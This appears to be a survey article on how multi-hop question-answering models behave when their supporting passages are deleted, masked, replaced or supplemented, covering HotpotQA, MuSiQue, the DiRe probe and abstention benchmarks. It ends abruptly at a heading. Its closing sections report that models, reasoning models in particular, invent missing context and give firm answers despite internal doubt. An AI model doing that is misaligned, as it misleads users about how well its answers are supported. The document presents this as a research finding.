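# How multi-hop question answering holds up when its context is removed, masked, replaced or added to

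## Multi-hop questions and four ways to change their context

Multi-hop question answering is a task in natural language processing in which a system must join facts from two or more pieces of text to answer a single question. Each step is a hop, and each hop needs one fact from the text. "When was the lead singer of Radiohead born?" takes two: one fact supplies the singer's name, Thom Yorke, and another supplies Yorke's date of birth. Thom Yorke is the linking entity here, the person, place or thing that a reader finds in one hop and needs in order to look up the next. (Many papers write "bridge entity".)

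Researchers use multi-hop questions to test whether language models can combine information rather than just find one sentence that resembles the question. But a model may answer correctly because it learned the fact in training or guessed well from the wording. So researchers also change the context, the text that comes with the question, by deleting a passage, masking a name, replacing a fact or adding misleading material, and then measure the effect on the answers.

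*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines the task formally. Given a question q and a set of passages C, the system should return an answer a if some subset of C with more than one passage entails that a answers q. Otherwise it should return a special value, Φ, for "unanswerable". Editing the passages can therefore change the correct output, possibly to Φ. Read strictly, the definition is too weak to exclude single-hop questions, because a passage that is enough to answer the question on its own is still enough when paired with any other. The definition should also require that no smaller set of passages would be enough, the condition that deletion experiments test.

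### What a benchmark item contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Each multi-hop item in a benchmark has a question, a reference answer, and a context made of two kinds of passage. Supporting passages, also called "gold passages", are those the benchmark's makers marked as containing a fact needed for a hop. Distractors are passages that aren't needed to answer the question. The makers usually shuffle the two kinds together so that a passage's position doesn't show which kind it is.

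Most experiments on altered contexts start from one of three benchmarks. For HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write 112,779 questions, each meant to require the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. In the usual setting, the model receives those two paragraphs and eight distractors that a word-matching search on the question retrieved from Wikipedia.

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each question comes with ten passages, two or four of which support the answer. About half of the questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two people lived longer.

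MuSiQue (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chains single-hop questions from older datasets into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, filtering out pairs in which a model could skip a hop. Each question has 20 passages. A second version pairs every question with an unanswerable copy, whose context lacks the answer to one of the hops.

### Exact match and F1

The usual scores for short answers, exact match (EM) and F1, come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a single-passage benchmark. EM is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let p be the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and r the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. Then F1 = 2pr / (p + r), averaged over all questions. If the reference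 is "Barack Obama" and the model writes "President Barack Obama", p is 2/3 and r is 1, so F1 is 0.8 and EM is 0.

Even crowd workers reached only 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 on SQuAD's test set, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. Language models, which tend to answer in sentences, fare worse. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) hand-marked 1,288 answers that eight models had given to questions from four benchmarks, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their marks correlated at 0.22 with EM, 0.40 with F1 and 0.85 with the best language model they tried as a judge.

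This matters more when someone has altered the context. A model that detects a gap in its evidence may hedge or explain itself, and the extra words lower EM and F1 even if the answer is the same. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) reports some sign of this. Prompting Llama-2-13B to reason step by step on HotpotQA raised its recall (the r above) from 57.5% to 59.9% but lowered its F1 from 50.8% to 47.9%, because the answers got longer.

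Some reference answers are also faulty. Ho and colleagues discarded 39 of the 200 questions they had sampled for hand-marking because the reference answer was wrong. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) hand-checked the questions that almost every model had failed in an 80-question sample of MuSiQue, and threw out seven. One of the seven asks which county borders Bancroft's county, but several do and the answer key accepts only one. Models score low on such questions even with the context intact, so their scores can't fall much further when evidence is missing.

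### One question, four changes

Bhuiya and colleagues illustrate their method with a question from HotpotQA: who made the 2003 remake of the 1983 overhead-view vehicular combat game by Bally Midway? One supporting passage is about Highway Pursuit, a computer game that Adam Dawes created as a remake of Spy Hunter. The other is about Spy Hunter, an overhead-view vehicular combat game that Bally Midway developed and released in arcades in 1983. A reader identifies Spy Hunter, the linking entity, from the description and then finds who remade it. The reference answer is "Adam Dawes".

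If the Spy Hunter passage is deleted, the text still connects Adam Dawes with a remake of Spy Hunter, but nothing connects Spy Hunter with Bally Midway. A careful reader should answer that the passages don't give enough information to settle the question, and might add that Dawes looks like the best candidate. That reply will probably be marked wrong against the reference answer, while a confident "Adam Dawes" gets full marks. People also guess when a passage is missing. Mavi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Min and colleagues in which humans scored 87.37 F1 on HotpotQA with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 with one supporting paragraph missing.

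The masked version restores the Spy Hunter passage but hides the game's name, and the correct response depends on how the name is hidden. If the editor writes the same placeholder, say "Game 7", in both passages, a reader can still tell that Dawes remade the Bally Midway title, and the answer is still Adam Dawes. If the editor blanks out the name, a reader can no longer tell that the two passages are about the same game, and should decline to answer, as after the deletion. QAngaroo, an older pair of multi-hop benchmarks, used unique placeholders for candidate answers so that models could not benefit from some answers being more frequent than others. A placeholder does not entirely prevent a model from using memory, since it may still recognise Spy Hunter from the year, the genre and the developer.

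Replacing a fact is a more direct test of memory. If "Adam Dawes" is changed to an invented name, Helen Marsh, wherever it occurs, a careful reader should answer "Helen Marsh", because the question is about the text provided. A model that answers "Adam Dawes" can only have got the name from parametric knowledge, meaning facts learned in training that it can recall without any context. An answer of "Helen Marsh" shows that the model took its final answer from the text, but not that it worked out which game the question describes, because Marsh may be the only person in the context who has remade a game.

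The last change keeps all the evidence and adds misleading passages. Bhuiya and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write two passages about a different game, Road Blaster. In this invented account, Atari developed the game in 1983 and Jonathan Fields remade it in 2003. The two passages form a false chain, a set of passages that link up like the true evidence but lead to a wrong answer. The genre and both dates fit the question but the developer doesn't, so the correct answer is still "Adam Dawes". GPT-4 gave that answer with the original passages, but answered "Jonathan Fields" when the Road Blaster passages were added.

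The same change in accuracy can therefore be good or bad, depending on how the context was altered. After the deletion, accuracy measured against "Adam Dawes" should fall, and a model that keeps its score has got the answer from somewhere other than the full chain. After consistent masking or the addition of passages, accuracy should stay about the same. After the replacement, it should fall sharply against the old reference answer but stay about the same against the new one, so a report on such an experiment needs to state which reference it used.

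### When accuracy survives a deletion

If a model still answers "Adam Dawes" without the Spy Hunter passage, it may have supplied the missing fact from memory. Spy Hunter is a famous arcade game, and a model may well have learned who made it. In that case the model did join two facts, one from the text and one from training. The result shows only that it did not need the text for both facts, not that it cannot reason over two hops.

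The model may instead have taken a shortcut, reaching the right answer without making every hop. The question asks for a person who made a remake, and Dawes may be the only such person in the ten passages. According to Mavi and colleagues, Min and colleagues judged by hand that 35% of HotpotQA questions can be answered just by matching the type of answer. Comparison questions are even easier to shortcut, because picking one of the two names at random is right about half the time. Such questions make up half of 2WikiMultiHopQA, so guessing alone should preserve a fair amount of accuracy on that dataset, whatever context is deleted.

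The fact may also appear elsewhere in the context. Annotators mark the passages from which they built the question, but they don't always check whether a distractor contains the same information. The marked passages can also overlap. Mavi and colleagues cite a count by Das and colleagues, who found that the answer appears in both supporting passages for about 20% of the HotpotQA questions they examined. An answer that survives for this reason reflects a flaw in the benchmark and isn't evidence about the model.

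Extra runs can narrow down how a model reached a correct answer. If it answers correctly from the question alone, it is drawing on memory or on cues in the wording. Trivedi and colleagues trained one model on the questions without passages and another on the passages without questions, to see how well each would do. An unmarked copy of the evidence is harder to rule out, because finding it means searching the remaining text.

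The experiments that add passages have a similar weakness. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that adversarial tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a large drop in performance reveals a problem, but a model that shows no drop may still lack the skill. The added passages may have been too easy to dismiss.

### When accuracy falls

A drop in accuracy after deleting a passage may not show that the model was using that passage. Models sometimes change their answers when someone removes text irrelevant to the question, so part of any drop may come from the editing itself. Experimenters can account for this with a control deletion, removing a similar amount of unneeded text and asking the question again.

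Tao and colleagues did this with three current models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They deleted the evidence for one hop at a time and, as a control, background text of matching length. In their detailed check on MuSiQue, the lengths of the two deletions differed by no more than five tokens (words or pieces of words) or 5%, whichever was larger. The table shows the three models' average accuracy in per cent.

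| Benchmark | Questions | Full context | One hop's evidence deleted | Control deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 |

Deleting evidence lowered accuracy by between 11.5 and 22 points, while the control deletions barely changed it. So the models were using the evidence on a fair number of questions, but they kept most of their accuracy without it. The rows are not strictly comparable. On MuSiQue the experimenters removed a whole supporting paragraph. On the other two datasets they removed only the marked sentences from one article, and the remaining sentences may hold clues. The controls match the amount of deleted text but not its position, so they can't rule out an effect of where the text was deleted.

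Average accuracy also hides how many individual answers change. On MuSiQue, between 2% and 3.5% of the answers that were right with the full context went wrong after the control deletion, but overall accuracy barely moved because other answers went from wrong to right. The effect is larger on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark built on long documents, where Tao and colleagues deleted a random fifth of the text. Of the answers that had been right, 8.0% to 12.8% became wrong, depending on the model. Answers that went from wrong to right offset 3.7 to 6.7 points of that loss, leaving a net fall of only 1.8 to 4.3 points. Measuring how many answers depended on the missing text therefore requires a question-by-question comparison.

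### Points and percentages

Papers report drops in two ways, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Here are invented accuracy scores for two models:

| | Full context | Evidence deleted | Drop in points | Relative drop | Control deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% | 88 |
| Model B | 45 | 30 | 15 | 33% | 35 |

Model A loses more points, but Model B loses a larger share of its starting score, a third against a fifth. The drop in points is the net number of correct answers lost per hundred questions. It can never exceed the starting score, which makes weak models look more robust. The relative drop corrects for the starting score but turns small changes into large percentages when that score is low. A fall from 10 to 5, for example, is a 50% drop. The control column shows that Model B loses 10 of its 15 points when the experimenter deletes text it did not need,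 which leaves only 5 points to attribute to the evidence, against 16 for Model A.

Bhuiya and colleagues report a relative decrease in F1 of up to 45%. This matches the result for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on questions with four misleading passages, where F1 fell 35.4 points, from 78.5 to 43.1.

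## Removing the linking passage in the DiRe probe

The year after HotpotQA appeared, two groups showed that a system could do well on it without combining facts. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that models designed to handle each sentence separately still answered many of the questions. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found the same for models that handle each paragraph separately, then worked out by hand why this was possible.

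The system pairs the question with each of the ten paragraphs and feeds each pair to BERT, a language model from 2018. For every paragraph, BERT produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The system returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest such score. Because BERT processes each paragraph separately, the system cannot use an entity that links one paragraph to another. It still scored 67.08 F1, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which could use information across paragraphs, scored 69.76.

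To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions that have a linking entity into types. (Comparison questions, HotpotQA's other kind, are not in this sample.)

| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? The context mentions several universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any. |
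| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary. |
| Really a one-hop question | 8% | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? One sentence has the answer. |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. So one paragraph was enough for 69 of the 100 questions, which fits with the small drop in human readers' scores when a supporting paragraph was missing. Most of each question was also unnecessary. The system still scored 52.13 when the experimenters kept only five words, starting from the question word, which would have shortened the Spy Hunter question to "Who created the 2003 remake".

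Comparison questions were harder to answer by shortcut. The system scored 54.46 on those that require both paragraphs, about what it would get by guessing between two names.

Min and colleagues tried to fix the weak distractors by choosing harder ones. For each question, they took 50 candidate paragraphs from Wikipedia and kept the eight that their own system rated most likely to contain the answer. The system's score fell to 46.84, but training it on distractors chosen the same way raised the score to 60.10, recovering about two thirds of the loss. Most of the drop therefore came from a mismatch between the training and test distractors, and the system could learn new cues.

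### Running the model on each half of the evidence

A one-paragraph system shows that a model can answer HotpotQA questions without connecting facts across paragraphs, but not whether a model that reads all ten paragraphs does so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out to measure this for any given model in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* "DiRe" is short for disconnected reasoning, which means reaching the answer from separate passages without connecting the facts in them.

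Their test, the DiRe probe, needs only a benchmark that marks its supporting passages. For a two-hop question it goes as follows:

1. Delete one supporting passage, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that passage back, delete the other one, and do the same.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model was more confident in, and score it against the reference.

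In the Spy Hunter example, suppose the model answers "Bally Midway" with low confidence when the Highway Pursuit passage is missing, and "Adam Dawes" with high confidence when the Spy Hunter passage is missing. The rule keeps "Adam Dawes", which is correct. The model never received both passages together, so it cannot have connected them, and the probe counts the answer as disconnected.

The general definition covers any number of hops. Let C be the context and F the set of supporting passages in it, and suppose F is split into two non-empty, disjoint parts, F₁ and F₂. A model meets the DiRe condition on a question if, for at least one such split, a trivial combination of its outputs on C without F₁ and C without F₂ gives the correct result. For answers, the combination is the more confident of the two. HotpotQA also requires models to identify the supporting passages, and for that task the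 combination is all the passages named in either run.

A question with n supporting passages has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 splits, which is one for two passages, three for three and seven for four. The probe tries them all because a model might connect two facts of a three-hop question but find the third without connecting it to them. A split that separates the two connected facts would miss that the third was found separately. Trying every split gives a model more chances to succeed by luck on questions with more passages, so the estimate is probably too high for them.

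Trivedi and colleagues use the probe to assess both models and benchmarks. To assess a model, they run it on the reduced contexts and give each question the lower of its full-context score and its probe score. The average of these is the part of the model's score that it could have got by disconnected reasoning, and they credit the rest to connected reasoning. To assess a benchmark, they train a strong model on the reduced contexts and see how high it can score.

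### How much of XLNet's score was left

XLNet, a 2019 language model that could take in all ten paragraphs at once, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA's answers. The DiRe probe accounted for all but 17.5 points of this, so a model that didn't connect information across paragraphs could have earned about three quarters of the score. The probe result is an average over three versions of the test, one with no extra training and two in which XLNet was first trained on 1% or 5% of the reduced contexts. Results differed little between versions.

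An older, much simpler recurrent network of the kind published with HotpotQA scored 60.2 F1, and the part of its score that disconnected reasoning could not account for was about the same size as XLNet's. On a stricter measure that also requires the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead overall but only 3 points ahead in that part. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA was progress in disconnected reasoning.

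One check on the probe used a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, so it cannot connect information across paragraphs. As expected, its score on the probe was almost identical to its ordinary score of 67.4.

XLNet trained on the reduced contexts scored 59.8 F1. The paper calls this an upper estimate of what disconnected reasoning can achieve on the benchmark, but the estimate depends on how strong the model is. A year later the same group repeated the measurement with a stronger system, trained on fewer questions, and got 68.8.

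### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

A model that ignores the connection between two passages should fail to detect when one of them is removed. Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to build a harder version of HotpotQA, using what they call contrastive support sufficiency. Each question appears with three contexts. One lacks the first supporting passage, another lacks the second, and the third has both but lacks a randomly chosen distractor, so that length doesn't reveal which context is complete. The model has to classify the evidence in each context as sufficient or insufficient, and for the complete one it also has to answer the question.

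If a model mislabels any context as sufficient or insufficient, it scores zero for that question. Otherwise, it gets its usual answer score on the complete context. A model that labels every context sufficient therefore scores zero, as does one that labels every context insufficient.

The highest score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning dropped from 59.8 to 40.7, and the score of the one-paragraph version of XLNet dropped from 67.4 to 44.1. These scores are still high for a test meant to require connected reasoning, because a model can learn to recognise each supporting passage separately and predict "sufficient" whenever it detects two, as the one-paragraph XLNet does.

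One of two other possible explanations for the drop is that getting three answers right is harder than getting one right. To test this, the experimenters gave XLNet three contexts per question, each complete except for a different random distractor, and required a correct answer on all three. XLNet's scores barely changed.

The labels could also be wrong if a distractor contains the same fact as the deleted passage. Crowd workers checked one randomly chosen distractor for each of 115 questions and found two that could stand in for a supporting passage. Each question has eight distractors, so at the same rate about one question in eight would have a stand-in. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that this would lower a human reader's exact match by 6.3 points, whereas the models lost roughly 18. Label noise could therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

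### Building questions that resist shortcuts

The transformation repairs an existing benchmark, whereas Trivedi and colleagues tried to prevent the problem when they built MuSiQue. This is hard because a shortcut can succeed more often than working through every hop. Suppose a model gets any single hop right with probability p, and can get the last hop right without the earlier ones with probability r. It gets all k hops right with probability pᵏ, which shrinks as the chain grows, while the shortcut always succeeds with probability r. With p = 0.8 and four hops, working through every hop succeeds 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time is the better strategy. A benchmark that rewards working through every hop therefore needs r to be below pᵏ.

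They started from existing single-hop questions and looked for pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Two filters then tested each pair, using Longformer, a model built for long texts:

- For the first hop, Longformer got the question with no passage at all. If its answers averaged an F1 of 0.5 or more, the question was too easy to answer from memory or from its wording, and it went out.
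- For the second hop, Longformer got the question with the linking entity masked ("Who succeeded ___?"), together with the true supporting passage and nine distractors. The question survived if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 when Longformer also failed to identify the supporting passage reliably.

Only 26.5% of second-hop questions survived, against 74.5% of first-hop questions. Crowd workers then wrote the surviving chains up as natural questions.

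The test set also shares no single-hop question, answer or supporting passage with the training set. The distractors are drawn from passages that support other questions, so a model can't pick out the supporting passages by their style. With 20 passages per question, a model that never saw the question identified the supporting passages with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, and 0 when they came from passages that support other questions.

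The next table shows answer F1 for a model that reads one paragraph and for a Longformer that reads the whole context. All the models trained on about 20,000 questions.

| Dataset | One paragraph | Whole context | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.1 | 72.9 | 12.8 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
| MuSiQue without the two filters | 59.2 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
| MuSiQue with a random train-test split | 85.1 | 87.3 | 2.2 |

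The filters work, because without them a model gains almost nothing from reading more than one paragraph. The random split is even worse, since a model that saw the passages but no question scored 69.5 on it.

It is less clear that MuSiQue is harder to cheat on than its predecessors once its overall difficulty is taken into account. The one-paragraph model scores 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue, but every model does much worse on MuSiQue. The DiRe score, obtained by training a model on the reduced contexts, is 63.4 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 37.8 for MuSiQue. The same type of model scores 79.5 and 47.3 with the evidence intact, so the DiRe score is about 80% of the ordinary score on both datasets. This comparison is rough because the two models are trained differently, but it suggests that much of the drop in scores on MuSiQue comes from its general difficulty.

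How well the filters work also depends on the model used to run them. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the second-hop filter with models trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the validation questions failed it. Longformer's failure to answer a question without a passage also doesn't show that a current model would fail. A language model in 2026 could almost certainly name Namibia's first president without one.

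### Training on passages without the evidence

*Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) changes the training rather than the benchmark, aiming to make a model confident only when the passages support its answer. In the paper's example, a model is asked which country became independent when World War II ended. Given only "Korea got independence in 1945", it will answer Korea because no other country is mentioned.

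Lee and colleagues show the model passages that contain the answer without the evidence for it. Some consist of the answer sentence alone, some add irrelevant text to that sentence, and some pair one supporting paragraph with a distractor. The method also uses examples with the complete evidence, which people would normally have to mark by hand. Here a partly trained model is used instead. Starting from the answer sentence, a program adds one sentence at a time, choosing the one whose presence most raises the model's confidence in the right answer and whose absence most lowers it. On the training set, this found 87% of the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators had marked, though about four in ten of its picks were not among them. The "pseudo" in the paper's title refers to these machine-made labels.

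Lee and colleagues found that penalising the model for being confident on passages without evidence also lowers its confidence on well-supported answers. So they gave the model an extra output layer, trained that layer to guess from the incomplete passages, and pushed the main output layer's predictions away from those guesses.

The resulting model scored 70.21 F1 on HotpotQA, against 68.65 for a one-paragraph model like that of Min and colleagues. Lee and colleagues also report a challenge set of the 1,653 questions that the one-paragraph model had got completely wrong, so that model necessarily scores zero on it. Their own model scored 44.57. A fairer comparison is with the same baseline reading pairs of paragraphs, which scored 30.07. Most of that improvement seems to have come from other parts of the system, such as its selection of sentences. When Lee and colleagues removed both kinds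 of evidence example from training, their model still scored 40.75, so the examples added about four points.

Given a single paragraph, their model scored 32.61 on the full test set, less than half of the baseline's 68.65. Training had apparently made it much less likely to answer from partial evidence, although part of the drop may only reflect how rare such inputs were in training.

### What a successful probe proves

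If a model passes the DiRe probe by finding the answer with the evidence split in two, the benchmark question can be answered from its passages without connecting the two parts. The probe can't show whether the model skipped that connection when it had the full context.

A model can score well on part of its input and still use the rest when it has it, as an experiment on natural language inference shows. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models that see only the hypothesis do surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left cues in them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on both sentences relies on those cues. They picked examples where the cues gave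 the right label and rewrote the rest of the input by hand so that the label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara. Across 600 such edits, a model trained on the full input mostly predicted the new label. On the standard dataset, its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the sixth, from "open" to "implied". A follow-up on more tasks, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models sometimes rely on the cues, depending on the task and the data.

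The DiRe probe is better evidence than a hypothesis-only model, because it tests the same model that earned the original score. But it still tests that model when the evidence is incomplete. XLNet in its ordinary HotpotQA form had no option to decline to answer. "Adam Dawes" is the sensible guess without the Spy Hunter passage, and a model that guesses it may well use the passage when it is there. The human readers in the 2019 study, who were graduate students, are a clearer example than any model. They lost only about five points when a paragraph was missing, so the probe's subtraction would count at most that much of their score as connected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues accept in a footnote that behaviour on a partial context may differ from behaviour on the full one.

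For the same reason, the comparison between XLNet and the recurrent network is weaker than it looks. A better model is also better at guessing. If XLNet had improved at both connecting facts and guessing, it could also guess the answers to some of the questions it had become able to answer by connecting facts, and the probe would count those as disconnected. The part of the score not counted as disconnected could therefore stay the same even if XLNet had become better at connecting facts.

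A low score on partial input also does not prove that a dataset requires sound reasoning. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples of datasets whose exploitable patterns are visible only in the full input, so a partial-input test misses them. MuSiQue's low one-paragraph score therefore does not rule out shortcuts that need two paragraphs.

Memorisation is the complication that has grown most since 2020. Trivedi and colleagues warned that their probe would unfairly penalise a model that has memorised a missing fact and connects it correctly to the others. This mattered little for XLNet, but larger models have memorised far more. Llama-2-13B, which had no special training on HotpotQA, also kept much of its score when Bhuiya and colleagues removed the linking paragraph. Tao and colleagues found that correct answers from 2026 models survived about 73% of single-hop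 deletions on MuSiQue and 83% on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Models can therefore still answer many of these questions without all the evidence, but a surviving answer is now at least as likely to come from memory as from a shortcut in the text.

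## What models do when evidence is missing or masked

Current language models can decline to answer, unlike XLNet on HotpotQA, but ordinary scoring gives them no credit for doing so. With the Spy Hunter passage deleted, a lucky guess of "Adam Dawes" still scores higher than a justified refusal.

### Giving credit for declining

Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions twice, once with every passage and once with the evidence for one hop removed. The first model always answers. It gets 90 right with the complete contexts and, through memory and guessing, 60 right with the incomplete ones. The second gets 85 right with the complete contexts, declines on 80 of the incomplete ones and guesses on the other 20, getting 10 right. Plain accuracy is 75% for the first model and 47.5% for the second. Counting a refusal as correct when the context is incomplete puts the second model ahead,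 but a model that always declines would then score 50% without reading anything.

Trivedi and colleagues closed that loophole in MuSiQue by scoring each question together with its unanswerable copy, under the same all-or-nothing rule as in their harder version of HotpotQA. To make the copy, they pick one hop at random and keep its answer out of all 20 paragraphs, which removes unmarked copies of the fact as well as the marked passage. The first imaginary model scores 0, as does a model that always declines. The second scores between 65 and 80, depending on how often it both answers a question correctly and declines its unanswerable copy.

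| System (MuSiQue test set) | Answer F1, answerable questions only | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Selects paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Selects paragraphs and answers, one hop at a time | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| Longformer on the whole context | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| One paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Question only | 4.6 | 0.0 |

The systems that could use the whole context lost 14 to 18 points. The one-paragraph system lost nearly its whole score, as it should, because it has no way to detect from a single paragraph whether another is missing. The question-only system can't score at all because the two copies have the same wording, so it must give both the same verdict. One of the researchers checked the labels by hand on 50 random contexts and agreed with 45 of them.

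Paired scoring gives zero both to a model that never declines and to one that always does, so it doesn't show which mistake a model makes. Abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines) and abstention precision (the share of its refusals that were justified) distinguish the two. Paired scoring also penalises a model that supplies the missing fact from memory, which is harsh unless the instructions were to rely on the passages.

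### How often models answer anyway

To study missing evidence in unaltered contexts, researchers must first decide which contexts are incomplete. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a context that supports a false answer still counts as sufficient. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

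Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition of sufficient context and matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The researchers then sorted the contexts of three benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, by whether they were sufficient, and compared how models did on each group. With insufficient context, the leading models of the time still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Some of these correct answers remained after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer with no context. When the models didn't answer correctly, they tended to give a wrong answer rather than decline, especially on multi-hop questions. Smaller models often answered incorrectly or declined even when the context was sufficient.

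These figures depend on the labels, and the MuSiQue labels look doubtful. Gemini marked 55.4% of the sampled MuSiQue contexts as insufficient, although all of them came from the answerable half of the benchmark. Joren and colleagues cut each context at 6,000 tokens, but that explains little, since a limit of 10,000 gave almost the same share. The hand check of 50 MuSiQue contexts, about half of them answerable, found five bad labels in all. If the 55.4% were right, it should have found around 14 among the answerable contexts alone.

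In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ran the same rating method with OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and compared its ratings with the benchmarks' own labels. They made insufficient contexts for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA by removing supporting passages. In their alternative method, a small model proposes five times what the context lacks, and GPT-4o checks whether the information in the most typical proposal is actually absent.

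| Benchmark | Rating by Joren and colleagues' method (% correct) | Naming what is missing, then checking (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| MuSiQue, answerable version | 64.9 | 71.9 |
| MuSiQue, paired version | 59.5 | 72.1 |

About half the contexts in the paired version are unanswerable, so always giving the same verdict would be right about 50% of the time, and the rating method does only a little better. It probably marks too many of MuSiQue's longer chains as incomplete. If so, some of the "correct answers without sufficient context" came from adequate contexts. This problem affects the HotpotQA figures less, because there Joren and colleagues used five passages retrieved by search, which can easily miss one that is needed.

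Before running these tests, Jain and Garimella removed every question that GPT-4o could answer with no passages, which was 69% of the questions in HotpotQA, 55% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 38% in MuSiQue's answerable version. GPT-4o must have guessed some of these correctly by luck, especially the comparison questions. Even so, when an experimenter deletes a passage from HotpotQA and tests a model of this calibre, the model could more often than not have answered the question without any context.

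### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention on a much wider range of material, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including MuSiQue. The questions are unanswerable for reasons such as a false premise, a fact nobody knows or a context that lacks a key detail. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. A second language model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time.

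Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Precision was generally high, so the models usually erred by answering questions they should have declined. Model size made almost no difference, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out their steps, were worse at recognizing missing information than the ordinary models they were built from. The two they tested, a Llama 3.3 model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, which was built on Qwen 2.5, abstained 24% less on average. They often made up the missing context, and they sometimes gave a firm final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing them more tokens to think raised their accuracy on answerable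 problems but generally lowered abstention further. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models get the most training. Several of the mathematics and science tests closely resemble a deleted hop, because the researchers made them by cutting everything before the final question from a worked problem.

Whether a model abstains seems to depend on its stage of training. Tülu 3 is a series of models with a checkpoint released after each stage. The full sequence of stages improved abstention in general but did little for questions whose context lacks a detail, the kind most similar to questions with a deleted passage. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention, probably because "I can't tell" gets no reward while a guess sometimes does.

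The evidence on reasoning is still thin because it rests on two pairs of open models. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained better than GPT-4o on some datasets, though not overall. A carefully worded instruction also made models abstain more, so part of the failure comes from how they interpret the task. Every model in the comparison dates from 2025 or earlier. The accuracy that Tao and colleagues' 2026 models kept after a deletion shows that newer models still often answer without the evidence, but it doesn't show how often they declined to answer the other questions.

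### Blanking the hops of a video

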